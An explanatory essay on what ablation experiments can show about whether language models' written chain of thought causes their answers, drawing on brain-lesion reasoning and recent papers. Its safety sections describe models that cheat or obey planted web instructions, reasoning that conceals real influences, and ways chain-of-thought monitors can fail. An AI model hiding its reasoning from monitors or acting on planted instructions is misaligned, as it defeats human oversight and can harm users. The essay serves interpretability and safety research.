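# What ablation experiments can and cannot show about whether AI reasoning causes behavior

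## Stated reasoning, causation and ablation: the background

A language model is a program that continues text. Before answering a question or taking an action, most current models write out reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. It reads like an explanation, with steps, reasons and sometimes motives. Researchers often investigate whether those steps and reasons helped cause what the model did next by using ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of a system and seeing what changes. The part may be a sentence of the chain of thought, some of the numerical activity inside the model, or some of its weights, the numbers set by training. Neurologists have long reasoned in the same way from the effects of brain damage.

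### How a model writes and rereads its reasoning

A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer. Each token in the chain of thought is therefore an output that becomes part of the input for every later token.

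In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, to add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. Given 204 + 443, the model writes that 204 + 400 makes 604, that 604 + 40 makes 644, and that 644 + 3 makes 647. It then states the sum, repeats it as the number to output, and answers 647. When the model writes 644, it can use the 604 already in its input. But the original 204 and 443 are in its input too, and nothing in the model's design forces it to use the sums it has written.

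Within the model's stack of layers, information moves upward and across to later tokens, never back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a high layer can re-enter a low one only as a written token. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory, though adding two three-digit numbers probably takes too few steps to require this.

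Later tokens also draw on more than the visible words. *CASE* (2026), a paper on training models to rely on their reasoning, distinguishes the written chain from the internal states that form at each of its tokens while the question is still in the context. An experimenter can change either the "604" in the text or the activity stored at "604".

### Why it matters whether the text is a cause

Most of the interest comes from safety. A monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misconduct. Korbak and about forty co-authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argued that developers should invest in such monitoring because models that cheat or follow planted instructions often state this openly ("Let's hack"). Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain of Thought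 Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that leading labs already use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also supports the method in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), but warns that technical and commercial pressure could end it.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain-of-thought monitor might work. On hard tasks, the model may need to write down its reasoning to act at all, and on easier tasks it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. Jia and Mu (2026) go further in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, arguing that a monitor is informative only if the chain causally shapes the output. That seems too strong. Doctors look for a rash when diagnosing measles, even though the rash doesn't cause the disease. Similarly, if a hidden process produces both a bad act and an incriminating sentence, the sentence is good evidence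 of the act as long as the two occur together. But training could remove the sentence without removing the act. A clean chain of thought is also weak evidence of innocence wherever the model could have acted without writing anything down.

Researchers also rely on the text for other purposes. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. It classified 217 of them as basing a central part of their method, or a safety argument, on the assumption that the text is a true account of the model's computation. It classified 14 of the 35 medical papers the same way.

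### Four causal structures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew the possible relations between an instruction, a chain of thought and an answer as four diagrams. Adapted slightly to 204 + 443, they are these:

- The text produces the answer. The model gets 644 from the written 604, gets 647 from the written 644, and copies it out. The question affects the answer only by way of the text.
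- A hidden computation produces both. The model reaches 647 internally on reading the question, and that result steers the working and also supplies the answer.
- Both routes are active. The model computes the sum internally and also reads it off the page, and the answer depends on how much weight each route gets.
- The text is ignored. The model writes some working because the prompt asks for working, and gets the answer by an unrelated calculation.

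Two edits help to tell them apart. The first keeps the question but replaces the working with that for a different sum, say 204 + 243 = 447. The second changes the question to 204 + 243 but keeps the original working, which ends in 647.

| Structure | Answer if only the text changes | Answer if only the question changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text produces the answer | 447 | 647 |
| Hidden computation produces both | 647 | 447 |
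| Both routes active | either | either |
| Text ignored | 647 | 447 |

Editing the text or the question alone cannot show whether a hidden computation produces both the text and the answer or whether the model ignores the text. In both cases the answer depends only on the question, a pattern that *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls skip-step reasoning. The difference matters a great deal to a monitor, because if a hidden computation produces both, the text still carries information about that computation. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the hidden computation and checking whether the text changes with it.

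Bao and colleagues ran edits of this kind on models from 2023. On long additions, GPT-3.5 was right 78.2% of the time with its own working, 76.8% with perfect working, and 76.4% with random digits scattered through the working, so the text made no detectable difference. When they held the working fixed and added a remark to the instruction suggesting a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 22.8%. They classed this as a hidden common cause. But on grade-school word problems, perfect working raised the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 100%, and corrupted working cut it to 1.8%. The mixed structure was the most common, appearing in ten of the 24 pairings of model and task. However, the sorting depends on which effects reached statistical significance, so an influence too weak to detect counts as none. Their fourth class holds only the cases where the answer responded detectably to neither the text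 nor the instruction, which makes it narrower than "text ignored".

Newer evidence on short sums points to the mixed structure. When Kang and colleagues changed a number in the working, the next number followed the change 39.3% of the time on average. More tellingly, the original number and the altered one often both had substantial probability in the same run, so the typical step was partly a real calculation and partly a justification of a result the model had reached another way. In longer problems, the balance shifts toward real calculation. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models small systems of equations and trained simple classifiers to read each variable's value from the internal activity. In one two-step problem, the classifiers recovered the final value at most 18% of the time before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain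 of thought, and every time once it was under way. A simple classifier can miss a value that the model stores in a complicated form, but Kudo and colleagues also found that altering the activity at the chain could change the answer, while altering it at the question could not.

### Necessity, sufficiency and overdetermination

A counterfactual cause is something without which the outcome would have differed. The written 604 is a counterfactual cause of 644 if replacing it with 404 would have led the model to write 444 instead.

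The chain of thought is necessary for the answer if the model could not have reached 647 without it. Bürger and colleagues measure this by making the model answer immediately, and count the chain as necessary if the answer then has a probability below 1%. The chain is sufficient if its content fixes the answer whatever else is in the input. For example, if the working ends in 447, the model answers 447 even when the question is 204 + 443. A chain can be sufficient without being necessary, because a model that can do the sum in one pass may still copy the answer from its working.

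An outcome is overdetermined when two or more things are each enough to produce it. For example, a model's written working for 204 + 443 ends by giving the sum twice, once as the result and once as the number to output. Kang and colleagues changed only the last copy in 256 such sums, and the model gave the original answer every time. When they changed both copies, it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time. Someone who had run only the single edit would have concluded that the final line of working has no influence on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes the general point that a model that really reasons, but by several routes at once, looks as if its steps have no effect on its answer.

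### Four claims that need different evidence

The first claim is that models answer better when they write something first. Testing this only requires comparing answers with and without a chain of thought, and on hard problems the difference is often large. But the improvement may come from the extra pass through the model's layers that each token adds, and depend little on what the tokens mean. Bao and colleagues cite work in which models solved algorithmic problems after writing filler tokens instead of reasoning.

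A stronger claim is that the content of a particular step determines the answer. If so, changing 604 to 404 should change the answer to 447, not to some other wrong number. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) use this test in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* because a damaged answer shows only that the tokens mattered in some way. A step is usually called "load-bearing" if its content makes a difference in the ordinary, unedited run. How often steps are load-bearing varies with the task. When Jia and Mu altered a number in one step and had Gemma-2-9B continue from there, the error reached the final answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems and in 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

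Another claim is that a stated motive caused an action. Korbak and colleagues quote a model that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Deleting that sentence tests whether the sentence affected the action. The motive could remain, because the website's instruction is still in the input and can influence the model directly. Testing the motive requires removing the instruction. A transfer made with the instruction present does not show that the instruction caused it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) observes of such tests in general that the model might have produced the same outcome anyway.

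The last claim is that the text describes the process that really produced the outcome. Stated reasoning that does this is called faithful. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements: the steps must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, they must include every important cause, and they must follow proper standards of reasoning. The fourth is an odd requirement for faithfulness, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately, and they concede that it is not strict.

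### How a text can have an effect without being faithful

The experiments of Bürger and colleagues show this most directly. They gave Qwen3-8B the records of thyroid patients, with 22 attributes each, and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. They then removed one attribute from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled a thousand or more chains of thought with it and without it. If *p*₁ is the rate of correct answers with the attribute present and *p*₀ the rate without it, then

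(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the attribute must have influenced. (With made-up rates of 50% and 40%, the share would be a fifth.) The calculation assumes that the other routes to the right diagnosis work no better when the attribute is there.

They kept only cases in which the model could not reach the diagnosis without a chain of thought. In those cases the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the chains almost never gave it as a factor. For one of the diagnoses, the experimenters took chains written without the patient's sex, kept them fixed, and put the sex back into the record at the point where the answer had settled. This moved the answer by only about 7% of the full effect. Most of the influence therefore came through the writing of the chain, even though the chain did not disclose it. The experiments used small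 models and harmless tasks, and the result holds for collections of answers, so no one can say which individual diagnoses the patient's sex changed.

A text can also have an effect through something other than its plain meaning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for such encoded reasoning by paraphrasing the chain of thought. If a paraphrase that preserves the meaning breaks the reasoning, the reasoning depended on something besides that meaning.

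A model's written working can also describe its computation accurately without influencing the answer. This would happen if a model added hundreds, tens and units internally and its working happened to list those operations. In practice, such descriptions are often wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the 1, as taught in school. That explanation came after the answer and so could not have caused it. It is therefore evidence about the accuracy of the model's reports, not about the influence of its working.

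Part of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "faithful". *CASE* calls a model faithful if the instruction affects the answer only through the chain of thought, while *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires that the process be correct and that the answer change when the process does. Both properties are reasonable to want, but neither guarantees that the text correctly describes the model's reasoning. In the thyroid chains, the answer depends on text that is far from a correct description.

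### Ablation and lesion

A lesion is damage to part of a brain from a stroke, an injury or surgery. Researchers can infer what the damaged part did by comparing brains with and without the damage, and ablation applies the same method to parts of a language model. Anthropic describes an ablation experiment, modelled on neuroscience, in which Claude was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, activity representing "rabbit" had already appeared inside the model. When the researchers subtracted that activity, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The planned word was thus a counterfactual cause of the line, although no reader could have seen it in the text beforehand.

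In the 204 + 443 example, an experimenter could delete the written 604, suppress the activity stored at that token, or disable the weights that do the adding. These are all ablations, but each tests a different causal link. Each compares an ordinary run with an altered one, and treating the difference as the contribution of the ablated part assumes that everything else kept working as before.

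## What brain-lesion studies must assume, and which assumptions hold for language models

After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM, he could no longer commit new events to long-term memory. Inferring that those parts help store new memories in healthy people requires assumptions about how one damaged brain relates to healthy ones. Alfonso Caramazza spelled out these assumptions in the 1980s for cognitive neuropsychology, the branch of psychology that studies patients with brain damage to learn about the normal mind. Researchers need most of the same assumptions to interpret ablation experiments on language models.

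### From damage to normal function

According to *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), the first assumption is that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, like a stereo system whose amplifier still works when the turntable breaks. *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017) adds the physical assumption that local damage can impair one component and leave the others intact.

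The second assumption is subtractivity, which Caramazza called transparency. It holds that the damaged system is the old system with something missing. Max Coltheart wrote in 2001 that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". If HM's brain had built a new way of handling memory after the operation, tests of his memory would measure the new system and reveal little about how other people's memory works. Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that brain scans of healthy people also depend on the other assumptions, but only lesion research needs this one.

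Subtractivity is clearly violated only if a patient develops a new kind of processing that healthy people lack. Davies notes that a patient who relearns an old task by using intact components in a new way does not violate it. According to Fischer-Baum and Campana, the assumption can also hold when a function moves to another brain region after a stroke, because it concerns the kinds of processing in the mind, not where in the brain they happen. They think a new kind of processing is very unlikely, mainly because conclusions drawn from patients have agreed with results from other methods. This agreement is a reason to trust the field as a whole, but it gives less support to a single experiment. Even when subtractivity holds, researchers can be wrong about where a function is normally located, because it may have moved after the damage.

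The third assumption, universality, is that all healthy people share one architecture. The components may work better in some people than in others, but every healthy person has all of them. Without this assumption, we could not infer anything about other people from a patient's deficit. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, thought it probably false. Goldberg, a native Russian speaker who moved to the United States as a young adult, had never learned the names of flowers and fishes in either language. If Goldberg had then had a stroke, an examiner might have mistaken this gap for a striking selective loss caused by the stroke. Goldberg describes general brain damage as wiping out a person's weaker abilities while the stronger ones remain visible.

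### Lashley's rats: involvement and dedication

Even if all these assumptions hold, a lesion experiment shows less than it seems to, as Karl Lashley's work illustrates. According to W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, Lashley trained large numbers of white rats on mazes and other tasks, then removed varying parts of their brains. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported that rats lost a learned habit of telling bright from dark only after damage to the area striata, the main visual region of the cortex. They also lost the maze habit after damage to the area striata, but equally large damage anywhere else in the cortex had the same effect.

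An experimenter who had removed only the area striata, and tested only the maze, could have correctly said that the region was involved in running mazes, but would have been wrong to call it the maze region. Davies, drawing on the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, separates two questions. The first is whether a function depends on this region and not on others, which requires lesions elsewhere to answer. The second is whether the region is dedicated to that function, which requires tests of other functions. In Lashley's rats, the brightness habit depended on the area striata alone, but the region was not dedicated to that habit, because rats that lost the region also lost their maze habit.

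Testing whether a lesion spares other functions can also mislead, because some functions are easier to disrupt than others. Lashley found that any lesion of more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while lesions of as much as 50% left the habit of a simpler maze unaffected. A 30% lesion would therefore disrupt the complex habit and spare the simple one, even though neither has a region to itself. If an ablation ruins a model's answers to long problems but not to short ones, the reason may likewise be only that the long answers are easier to disrupt. Teuber proposed double dissociation, in which each of two lesions impairs the function that the other spares, partly to rule out this explanation.

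### Farah's objection

Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that undamaged parts probably do not, in general, keep working as they did before the damage. She called the assumption that they do the locality assumption. In an interactive network, parts send signals to one another in both directions, so each part's activity depends on the others. Damage to one part therefore changes processing elsewhere immediately, before any regrowth or relearning.

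One of Farah's examples was the selective loss of knowledge about living things. Under the locality assumption, this loss suggests that the healthy mind has a separate store of knowledge about living things, which the injury damaged. Without the assumption, the same loss could arise with no such store. If people know animals mainly by how they look and tools mainly by what they are for, damage to visual knowledge would impair knowledge of animals most. Because visual and non-visual knowledge support each other, the damage could also impair non-visual knowledge of animals. Farah's other examples were patients who have trouble moving their visual attention away from something and patients who no longer consciously recognise faces. She argued that dropping locality leads to a more plausible account of the normal mind in all three cases.

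*Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary published with the article, accepts the criticism but not all of the approach that usually came with it, in which each item of knowledge is spread over many units. A theory can use one unit to represent one thing and still let the units interact. The commentary adds that many neuropsychologists already shared Farah's insight, and that much recent theory did not assume locality.

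Farah (1997), in *More interactions on the interactive brain*, complained that readers had mistaken the claim that modularity does not always hold for the much stronger claim that it never does. The similar words "locality" and "localization" had added to the confusion. A function can have a definite place in the brain even if damage to that place can disturb everything connected to it.

Even if only some brain systems are interactive, a researcher who does not know beforehand which ones cannot infer normal function directly from a deficit. Farah proposed that researchers keep using lesion evidence but start from different assumptions, which in practice means asking how a whole interacting network would behave with one part damaged.

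### The Donkey Kong transistor

Because no one fully understands the brain, it is hard to tell when lesion reasoning has gone wrong. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried it on a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Experimenters could inspect or alter any of its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches).

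Three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, stood in for an animal's behaviors. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, started each game and checked whether the machine got as far as drawing the first frame. For 1,565 of the transistors, this made no difference. For 1,560 others, none of the games started. Another 200 each stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than there are transistors.)

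A transistor can be necessary for starting only one of three games without being dedicated to that game. Ordinary lesion reasoning would label a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a Donkey Kong transistor, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The transistors make up simple circuits, such as one that adds binary digits, and such a circuit does the same job whatever program is running. Of the three games, only Donkey Kong has opening instructions that use the circuit in a way the fault disrupts. A fourth game might need the same transistor.

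Some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal seemed harmless may matter later in the games, because Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each one. They "removed" a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. A transistor stuck on can feed a false signal to the rest of the chip, so some of the failures may have come from that signal rather than from the loss of the transistor's normal function.

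Jonas and Kording had nearly ideal conditions for a lesion study. The chip is deterministic and does not heal, and they could place each fault exactly and compare the result with an undamaged copy. They still could not reliably infer what a part does from the effect of damaging it, because starting a game uses so much of the chip at once. They write that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could also have controlled the exact code the processor was running, for instance by having it do the same mathematical operation at every step. If that operation were addition, a fault that stopped it would point to an adder. Better theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. They also wanted methods of analysis that search for hierarchical structure or draw on several processors. In work on chains of thought, sums like 204 + 443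 come close to the kind of task they had in mind, while testing whether a model behaved honestly is more like starting a game.

The choice of part also matters. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with faulty video and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She concludes that the card is necessary for video. Brown rightly objects that this doesn't explain how a computer works, but the neuropsychologist's conclusion about the card is correct. A video card is a real unit with one main job, and displaying a picture matches that job. Jonas and Kording likewise allow that destroying the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, though they would not call that understanding. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a stated reason led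 to an action can often find out without understanding how the model works, provided the reason is a distinct unit like the video card.

### The same assumptions in a language model

Brains and language models are alike in that both consist of many connected parts, and nobody has a full account of what the parts do. They differ on most of the practical conditions of a lesion experiment:

| | Brain lesion | Ablation inside a model | Edited chain of thought |
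|---|---|---|---|
| Intact system for comparison | Usually other people | The same model on the same input | The same model on the same input |
| Shared architecture | Assumed for all healthy people | Certain for copies, not for other models | Certain for copies, not for other models |
| Placement | Wherever the injury fell or the surgeon cut | Any chosen value at any token | Any chosen words |
| Reversal | Usually impossible | Immediate | Immediate |
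| Healing and relearning | Common | None while the weights stay fixed | None while the weights stay fixed |
| What goes missing | Tissue that processes signals | A signal, or weights that process signals | Text the model would have read |

Universality is the least troublesome assumption for language models. Copies of a model have identical weights, so a result from one copy holds for all of them. The experimenter can also run the intact model on the same question, which would reveal a gap that existed before the ablation, like Goldberg's missing fish names. The program picks tokens partly at random, but the experimenter can account for this by repeating the runs or comparing the probabilities directly.

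The guarantee does not extend to other models. Bao and colleagues found that causal structure varied across models and tasks. A finding about one model is therefore a case study, and it may not hold for the same model after further training.

Caramazza argued that averaging patients' scores is meaningless unless their injuries are identical in every way that matters to the theory. Averages can also mislead in language-model studies, even when every run gets the same edit, because the runs may work differently. If an edit changes 40% of a model's answers, the edited step may have a moderate influence in every run, or it may determine the answer in 40% of runs and have no effect in the rest. Kang and colleagues could distinguish these cases in their arithmetic problems because they examined the probabilities within individual runs.

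A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, including neighbouring areas with quite different functions. An experimenter with access to a language model's internals can be far more precise, suppressing one value at one token, then restoring it and trying the next. But as the chip experiment showed, a precisely placed fault reveals little unless the damaged part is a meaningful unit, so the assumption that components are partly independent is hard to judge. Sentences in the written reasoning may not match steps in the computation, since a step can take up half a sentence or run across several. Inside the model, researchers choose how to divide up the activity, and a poor choice may isolate only a fragment of a working component, like half an adder on a chip.

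The division sometimes seems to be right. When Anthropic's researchers removed the rhyme word that Claude had planned for a couplet, Claude used another word that rhymed, so whatever handles rhyme evidently still worked.

Subtractivity is more doubtful, although in one sense it holds better for a model than for any brain. The weights stay fixed during the experiment, so every unablated part applies the same rule to its input as before. Farah's objection is also somewhat weaker within a single pass, because ablating a layer changes nothing in the layers below it.

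But the layers above receive altered input, and the fixed rules they apply can give strange results on input unlike anything in training. Once the model writes another token, the bottom layers process that token too, so the disturbance can reach every layer. Over a chain of thought hundreds of tokens long, a model is therefore much more like the interactive systems that worried Farah.

Subtractivity, as neuropsychologists define it, also allows the remaining parts of a system to change what they do. A patient may use intact components in a new way, and a model with a step missing may reach the answer by another route that was available all along. Coltheart's condition still holds, because nothing new has entered the system. But an experimenter who takes the difference between the ordinary run and the altered one as the missing step's contribution will get the wrong number, because that calculation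 is valid only if the remaining parts do what they did in the ordinary run. This is a stronger condition than subtractivity, and fixed weights do not guarantee it.

### A sentence is something the model reads

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought removes information but leaves the model intact, whereas a brain lesion destroys tissue that processes information. The deletion is more like tearing a page out of the notes a person is working from. This may show whether the person needed that page, but it won't show which part of the brain does arithmetic.

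This changes what it means for a part to be dedicated to a function. A transistor has a function even when a game doesn't use it, whereas a written "604" has an effect only through what the model does with it at later tokens. The model might add 40 to it at one point, copy it at another and ignore it everywhere else. A sentence's function therefore consists of where the model uses it and what results. A model can also write a deleted step again, much as a person can redo a sum from a lost page.

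Changing 604 to 404 is a substitution, not a removal. It is more like Jonas and Kording's transistor stuck on, because the model gets a definite wrong signal in place of the right one. Even if the answer follows the altered number, the model might have reached the right answer with no number there.

Even when an experimenter deletes a sentence from a model's reasoning without replacing it, the remaining sentences form a new text with its own meaning. Suppose a model deliberating about a bank transfer has written "But this website may not be trustworthy". Without that sentence, the rest may read as a confident case for sending the money. Similarly, removing the middle step from a three-step sum makes the remaining working look careless. A model trained on human writing may continue careless work carelessly, and then the answer gets worse for a reason that has little to do with the missing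 number.

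## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

An experimenter can remove part of the text, the internal activity or the weights, but something always takes the place of what was removed. Inside the model, for instance, the next layer requires a number at every position, so even a zero acts as a signal. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the replacement as well as the removal.

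Whatever the method, the result is a difference between two distributions of outcomes. For an edit to the text, it is

P(*y* | question, original reasoning) − P(*y* | question, edited reasoning)

where *y* is an outcome that the experimenter picks. For a cut inside the model, the second term comes from the altered model instead. A correct answer, the same answer as before and one particular wrong answer are all possible choices of *y*, and they can give different verdicts on the same edit.

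### Cutting the text

Most text experiments descend from four tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran on an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collected 100 chains of thought per question, most of them three to six sentences long, and edited the chains in these ways:

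- They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer at once.
- They had a second model rewrite one sentence with a mistake in it. The first model then wrote the rest of the chain from there and answered.
- They had a model that could not see the question paraphrase the beginning of the chain, and again let the first model finish it.
- They replaced the whole chain with filler, a row of dots.

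For the first two tests, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original chain was kept, and measured the area above the curve, which is 0 if the edit never changes the answer. On algebra word problems, the area was 0.44 when the chain was stopped early and 0.52 when a mistake was added. On easy school science questions, it was 0.02 and 0.07. The model's answers with and without the chain differed more than 60% of the time in algebra, and less than 10% of the time on the three question sets where the chain mattered least.

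Stopping the chain early shows whether the rest of the text still affects the answer. Removing the whole chain and counting correct answers also tests the modest claim that models answer better when they write something first. However, accuracy alone can miss the chain's effect on answers. On a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the area for stopping early was 0.26, the second highest of the eight. The text was changing many answers, but the changes either cancelled out in the score or replaced one wrong answer with another.

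Inserting a mistake into a reasoning step helps test the stronger claim that the step's content determines the answer, but a changed answer does not establish that claim. In one published example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The experimenters changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. The altered text clearly affected the answer, but the model did not choose the answer that the text implied.

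Paraphrasing the written reasoning left accuracy close to the original on almost every question set, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. This removes one reason to doubt that the text describes the model's real reasoning, but doesn't show that the description is accurate. Lanham and colleagues presented each of their four tests as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness. They had no independent way to observe the model's reasoning and check the results against it.

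None of the four tests removes a single step and leaves the rest alone. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this by deleting each step in turn, keeping all the later text as the model first wrote it, and measuring how much less probable each later step becomes:

log P(later step | all earlier text) − log P(later step | all earlier text except the deleted step)

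The model generates no new text, so each deletion requires only one pass over the existing text, and the results show which steps support which. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) also separates a step's dependence on the steps that logically support it from its dependence on everything else.

Deleting a step while keeping the later text fixed tests only whether the answer depends on that step directly. In the sum 204 + 443, if the written 604 is deleted but 644 is still on the page, the model can reach 647 as easily as before, but 604 may still be the reason it wrote 644. Wei and colleagues can detect that indirect influence because they also measure the effect on 644. Lanham and colleagues included it in their mistake test by having the model write the rest of the chain again, which also lets the model correct the mistake. Wei and colleagues fit a linear model, in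 which every step adds a fixed amount of support, so their map cannot represent two steps that each make the other unnecessary.

### Filler is no longer a blank

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a model's reasoning with a row of dots gave no better accuracy than no reasoning at all, and slightly worse accuracy on two question sets. They concluded that the benefit of a chain of thought does not come merely from the extra computation that more tokens allow. This was a reasonable conclusion about their model, but it no longer holds for many newer ones.

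*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition mathematics problems right when forced to answer immediately, and 51% when a meaningless counting sequence came before the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a much larger gain on small systems of equations, where filler raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61%. They could also read intermediate results from the model's activity at the filler dots. When they replaced that activity with activity from a run on a different question, the other question's answer became much more probable, so the model was using what it had computed there.

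This changes how to read a filler experiment. If an answer survives the replacement of the chain by dots, the chain may have been idle, or the model may have done the same work silently over the dots. A better design compares three conditions:

- P(correct | filler) − P(correct | nothing) estimates the effect of having the extra tokens.
- P(correct | chain) − P(correct | filler) estimates the effect of what the chain adds to them.

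The choice of filler can itself change a model's performance. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind varied with the model, the task and the examples in the prompt. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, multiplied four-digit numbers correctly about 90% of the time. When the filler was a list of animals or colours, its accuracy fell almost to zero because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. An experimenter who had replaced a chain of thought with that list would have mistaken this drop for an effect of removing the chain. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replace the whole chain with a single "..." because they found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. A single token also leaves the model very little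 room for computation it doesn't write out.

### Scoring each step: true thinking and decoration

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known current measure for single steps in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They treat each sentence as a step and add a small random amount, between −3 and 3, to its numbers, or delete the sentence if it has none. Immediately after the step, they insert "The final result is" and measure the probability of *y*\*, the answer the model gave after its full chain.

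They do this twice. The first time, the earlier steps are intact, and the difference

*N* = P(*y*\* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(*y*\* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

indicates whether the answer needs the step. The second time, they have also altered the numbers in all the earlier steps, and the corresponding difference *S* indicates whether the step can produce the answer without their help. The True-Thinking Score is the average of the two sizes, (|*N*| + |*S*|) / 2. Including *S* is a real improvement over simple deletion. A correct check at the end of a calculation may make no difference while the calculation is intact, yet rescue the answer when the calculation contains an error.

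Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is very low, usually below 0.005, which is an average shift of half a percentage point. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored below that threshold, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare, and only 6.4% of a smaller model's steps scored above 0.3 on problems from a harder American competition. Some steps that read like careful self-checking ("Wait, let me compute this more accurately") were decorative.

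Two further experiments suggest that the scores are meaningful. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the model's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. Zhao and colleagues also computed the average difference in internal activity between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps, and added it to steps containing errors that a model with 7 billion weights had ignored. At the most effective layer, this made the model follow the error and lose the right answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. Subtracting the difference, to make the model ignore errors it had followed, worked in 56% of cases, but the random change worked in 27%, so this evidence is weaker.

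Calling a low-scoring step "decorative" is still an overstatement. In a long problem, a model might work out 604 at the start and need it ten steps later. If the experimenter interrupts right after that first step and asks for the final answer, the model probably can't give it, whether the step contains 604 or 607. The step then scores near zero even though everything after it depends on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss some causal pathways. They also found that later steps score higher on average. This limitation would produce that pattern, but later steps may also matter more. A low score is good evidence that a step had little immediate effect on the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model could have done without it.

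### Replacing internal activity

An experimenter working inside the model has to choose a number to put in place of the one removed. There are three common choices: zero, the component's average over many inputs, and its value from a run on some other input. (A component can be anything from a single value to a whole layer.)

Suppose one component carries the hundreds digit of the first number in a sum, so that for 204 + 443 its value stands for 2. Setting the value to zero switches the component off and shows whether the rest of the model can work without it. Setting it to its average gives the same value for every sum, so the later layers can no longer use this component to tell 204 from 704. This shows whether information about the particular sum mattered. Replacing it with the value from a run on 704 + 443 supplies a 7. If the model then answers 1,147, the experimenter has learned something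 about what the component carries, as well as that it matters.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why these choices can give very different numbers. Replacing a component's value harms a model's performance in two ways. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect most experimenters want to measure. It can also give later layers misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

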